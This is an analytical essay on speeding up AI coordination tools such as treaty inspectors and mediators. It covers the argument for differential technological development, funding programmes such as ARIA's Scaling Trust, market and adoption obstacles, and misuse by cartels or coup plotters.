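The usual argument for starting early comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that no ban on a commercially attractive technology can be fully enforced, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People have more control over which technologies arrive first, so Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that make the dangerous ones safer. People who accept this principle can still disagree about the best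 order. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, partly because it could advise on policy and reduce other risks.

The approach works only if people can predict a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *Differential technology development* that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the same work, adds that prediction is easiest when a technology acts directly on the danger and hardest when it has many uses. In his clearest example, quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put quantum-resistant methods in place first.

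An AI inspector also directly addresses a danger, the secret breach of a treaty. But it is useful only if a government lets it in, whereas a bank can install new encryption by itself. An AI negotiator fits the approach less well, because its effects depend on who uses it and for what.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI in the 2025 Forethought paper that lists tools for negotiation and verification, focusing on speeding up helpful applications. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that slowing down a risky technology turns everyone who wants it into an opponent, and that if one developer drops it, another may step in. A team can start building a useful tool without first solving these problems.

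Having coordination tools a few months sooner could matter. Suppose that AI systems able to do most AI research will arrive in 30 months, and that models good enough to serve as treaty inspectors will arrive in 26. If engineers then need eight months to collect test data, build the inspector and secure it, it will be ready in month 34, too late to help governments agree on a limit before the dangerous systems arrive. If they do most of that work beforehand, it could be ready in month 27. It can't be ready before month 26, because it depends on the underlying model. If inspecting takes a more capable model than automating AI research does, preparation can't make the inspector ready first.

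When a project needs nobody's consent, it is more likely to be funded, whether it is good or harmful. Suppose ten funders independently consider a good project and each has only a 20% chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one funds it is 89%. If the project is harmful and each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 65%. Sandberg uses the first half of this argument to support safety technologies, but it holds only for tools that make people safer.

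### Four levers

Forethought describes four ways to bring an application forward.

One way to speed up coordination tools is to supply data and ways of measuring success. AI systems tend to improve quickly at tasks that a computer can score, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. To train and test an AI treaty inspector, engineers could generate records of thousands of imaginary data centres, hide breaches in some of them, and count how many breaches the inspector finds and how many honest operators it accuses. False accusations would have to be very rare. An inspector that checked 200 sites every day and made one false accusation per thousand checks would make 73 a year, each of which could start a diplomatic dispute.

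Another way to speed up coordination tools is to build scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that helps it with a particular task. A treaty drafter could have a library of past agreements, a calculator that works out what a proposed compute threshold would allow, and a second model that looks for loopholes in each clause. The next generation of models might make all this unnecessary, but Forethought thinks building it can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time.

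As AI systems take over research, the allocation of computing power will matter more because the fields that get the most will advance fastest. An AI company could promise now that once its models can do security research, it will spend 5% of their time finding and fixing flaws in treaty inspection systems. A small team can pursue the other approaches alone, but changing how computing power is allocated requires persuading whoever controls it.

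The remaining way to speed up these tools is to remove barriers unrelated to the AI itself, such as a clumsy interface, a poor reputation or an institution that isn't ready. For example, American and Chinese engineers could agree now on how they would examine an AI mediator, then practise on an old dispute that no longer involves secrets.

For a slowdown treaty, creating test data and removing barriers look more useful than building scaffolding. Forethought points out that deep learning made earlier automatic translation tools obsolete, and that good datasets usually outlast tools built for one type of model.

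Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should focus on AI applications now, and that more than half could make sense later. They did not calculate these figures, which are their judgement. The 30% covers every application on their list, including automated alignment research, forecasting and the detection of new pandemics, so treaty tools would get only a small part of it.

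### What funders have paid for

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation advertised its *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* for people who wanted to start building AI tools for coordination and reasoning. It offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. Forethought says on its *Donate* page that the 2025 paper informed the call for fellows, and that Forethought's research in general led to the creation of a venture capital firm, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Forethought has an incentive to claim influence when raising money, so these statements are weak evidence of how much the paper changed.

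The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending far more. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another in untrusted environments. The programme funds open-source tools for negotiation and for reports that others can verify, as well as fundamental security research. Teams can get £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* argues for acting now because agents are becoming more capable, AI increasingly acts in the physical world, and advanced cryptography and trusted hardware are becoming practical.

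Part of the money pays for a contest in what ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page calls an Arena, a physical space where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, operating machines and selling real products, with a prize pool of several million pounds. The contest uses evaluation on a large scale to speed up coordination tools. Contestants will learn a lot about agents that cheat one another for money, but probably less about a government that falsifies the records of a whole data centre.

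The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Harvard University $213,707 for a 2024–2027 project on helping people negotiate in humanitarian crises. It also funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce. Some of the easier tools already exist. Forethought mentions Chord, a service that helps groups hold discussions.

These programmes mostly fund components, or practice in friendlier settings than a treaty between rivals. Anyone building an AI inspector could reuse much of what ARIA funds, but would still need a data centre to practise on and people with the skills of an intelligence agency to test the system by attacking it.

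### Whether the market would build them anyway

Companies have good commercial reasons to build AI that negotiates contracts, settles disputes or runs meetings. Forethought expects the market to do less for confidential monitoring, which may need a large investment before it works and whose benefits are spread widely. A philanthropist who funds a better AI contract negotiator may therefore only get it built a few months before a company would have built it anyway. The same money would probably speed up confidential monitoring by more.

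Forethought accepts that market forces may eventually erase most of the gains from speeding up these tools, and that automation may later make today's work very easy to repeat. It replies that the market might take a year or two to catch up. This is a good reply if the critical period falls within that time, but if it comes later, the early work might make no difference.

A treaty inspector also lacks the many customers that usually make a technology better and cheaper. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. An inspector for a treaty between Washington and Beijing would have two customers. Forethought suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, such as one that shows investors a company is viable without disclosing its accounts. Thousands of such audits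 would give developers experience that a treaty can't, including with companies that doctor their records.

### Whether the work would speed up AI in general

Building a better AI application might hasten dangerous AI. Forethought considers negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress and thinks their net effect on it is probably very small. The tools might attract more investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from work more central to AI progress. Forethought acknowledges that automating research in one field could help to automate it in others, and says that any such harm should be weighed against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

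A coordination tool can be worth building even if it speeds up dangerous AI, and its benefit doesn't have to be large. If delaying dangerous AI by a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing it forward by a week would raise the risk by about 0.02 points. A tool that brought it forward by a week would still be worth building if better coordination reduced the risk by more than that. If a year's delay would reduce the risk by ten points, the tool would have to reduce it by more than about 0.2 points.

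Some coordination tools would be riskier to speed up than others. Training a model in thousands of simulated negotiations would build strategic skills that a misaligned AI could use, while training a model to carry out inspections mostly would not.

### Whether diplomats would use them

Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business does. Unlike businesses, foreign ministries don't lose customers when a rival negotiates faster. Forethought also expects that wealthy users may benefit most from tools that need a lot of computing power, while agreements that involve whole societies lag behind.

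Security institutions can be slow to accept even a simple safety device. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with code locks. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, that their introduction lagged for many years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The delay occurred even though the president had authority over the officers concerned, and no one has such authority over both the American and Chinese governments.

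An AI mediator can help only if both governments adopt it. If each has a 30% chance of being ready when a crisis comes, and the two chances are independent, both will be ready 9% of the time. If each chance were 50%, both would be ready 25% of the time. The real chances are probably linked, since one government's use of a tool may reassure or alarm the other. A faster or more capable mediator adds little if neither ministry will let it see classified documents, so people who can improve a ministry's readiness may do more good than people who improve the model.

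Forethought's answer to slow adoption is to build trust early and openly. The builders of an AI mediator would probably have much less time to do that than the builders of RAINS had.

### Collusion and coups

Companies that fix prices face the same problems as governments negotiating an AI slowdown. They have to agree on terms without revealing too much, and each has to check that the others aren't cheating by offering secret discounts. An AI could do that check by reading every company's invoices and reporting only whether anyone undercut the agreed price. If it then erased everything, as a confidential mediator should, it would also destroy the evidence a court would need.

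Suppose that ten generals would each join a coup if at least six of the others did. None of them dares to ask, because any colleague might report the question. A confidential mediator could ask all ten and reveal the answers only if at least seven agreed. The same design protects Washington's negotiating limit from Beijing. Citizens who want to resist a dictator could use it too, and Forethought observes that tyrants have always tried to stop people from networking. But plotters may gain more than legitimate governments from an AI that keeps secrets, because governments already have embassies and lawyers to help them reach agreements and plotters don't.

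Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, describes two ways the future could go badly: one group could pull far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, or competition could erode the things people value that don't help them compete. Better bargaining and verification tools would help against the second but might cause the first if a small coalition got them before others did. She hopes for coalitions that grow by offering outsiders a share of the gains. She admits that the rich may gain more from such deals, but suggests that if all resources double every year, someone with half as much is only one year behind. That is reasonable comfort for a poor person in a growing economy, but much less for a government that fears its rival's weapons, since Washington and Beijing are racing to avoid being a year behind in AI.

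Forethought calls the tools it favours "defence-favoured", meaning that developers should choose versions that limit these harms. It argues that the benefits are very large, and that better coordination would help society resist cartels and coups. It thinks somebody will almost inevitably build the tools anyway, perhaps with less care. It considers some of them unlikely to be misused, such as facilitation that everybody can watch, or widely available software that predicts how a proposed constitution or voting rule would work in practice. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which tools are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

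If coordination tools will be built anyway, speeding them up brings both treaties and cartels forward by a few months. This somewhat weakens the case for acceleration, because early work would have to be justified mainly by its influence on which versions people build. The argument that misuse can be limited is also weakest for the tools that an AI slowdown would need most. The safest tools are open for everyone to examine, but a mediator or inspector working between rivals has to keep secrets.

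Developers could still limit who uses these tools. Sandberg concludes from the history of bans that they work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decisions. A treaty inspector that runs on guarded machines in data centres comes close to meeting these conditions, but a confidential negotiating app that anybody can rent does not. Governments could also require every confidential mediator to disclose who used it and on what subject, while keeping the contents secret. That would expose the generals, and a slowdown treaty would lose little, since everybody would know about the talks anyway. Even then, governments that can reach agreements more easily may also find it easier to bind themselves to threats.

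### Alignment research or campaigning instead

People who could build these tools could instead do direct technical work or political work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that speeding up AI applications will often have more leverage than direct technical work, because it helps direct much larger amounts of AI labour and fewer people have tried it. They also think it is easier to contribute to than political work, where many people compete for influence over a few important decisions.

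The first comparison doesn't favour treaty tools in particular, because automated alignment research is on the same list and offers the same leverage. Alignment research is also useful even if no government signs an agreement. A government that uses treaty tools would need some results of that research anyway, since it would want an AI inspector with no hidden loyalties. Treaty tools look better to someone who thinks that alignment will take longer than a race allows, and that extra time is therefore worth more than extra research.

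Suppose a slowdown needs both a trusted inspector and governments that want a deal, with a 20% chance of having the inspector in time and a 5% chance of having the governments. If these are independent, the chance of having both is 1%. Adding ten percentage points to the inspector's chance would raise this to 1.5%, while adding ten to the governments' chance would raise it to 3%. With these numbers, campaigning to persuade governments is the better use of effort unless gaining ten points there is more than four times as hard as gaining ten for the inspector. It may well be, since opponents will campaign against a slowdown but hardly anybody will oppose a benchmark.

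The two chances may also be linked. If an inspector caught a hidden training run in a public demonstration, campaigners for a pause would have an answer to Scott Bessent's claim that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. This would probably help them more than another open letter, but only if the reason officials gave for refusing to pause was their real one.

The choice also depends on a person's skills. Few alignment researchers know how a foreign ministry approves software, and most campaigners couldn't build an AI inspector. A former arms inspector, or a security engineer who has spent years looking for falsified records, might contribute more to treaty tools than to alignment research or campaigning.
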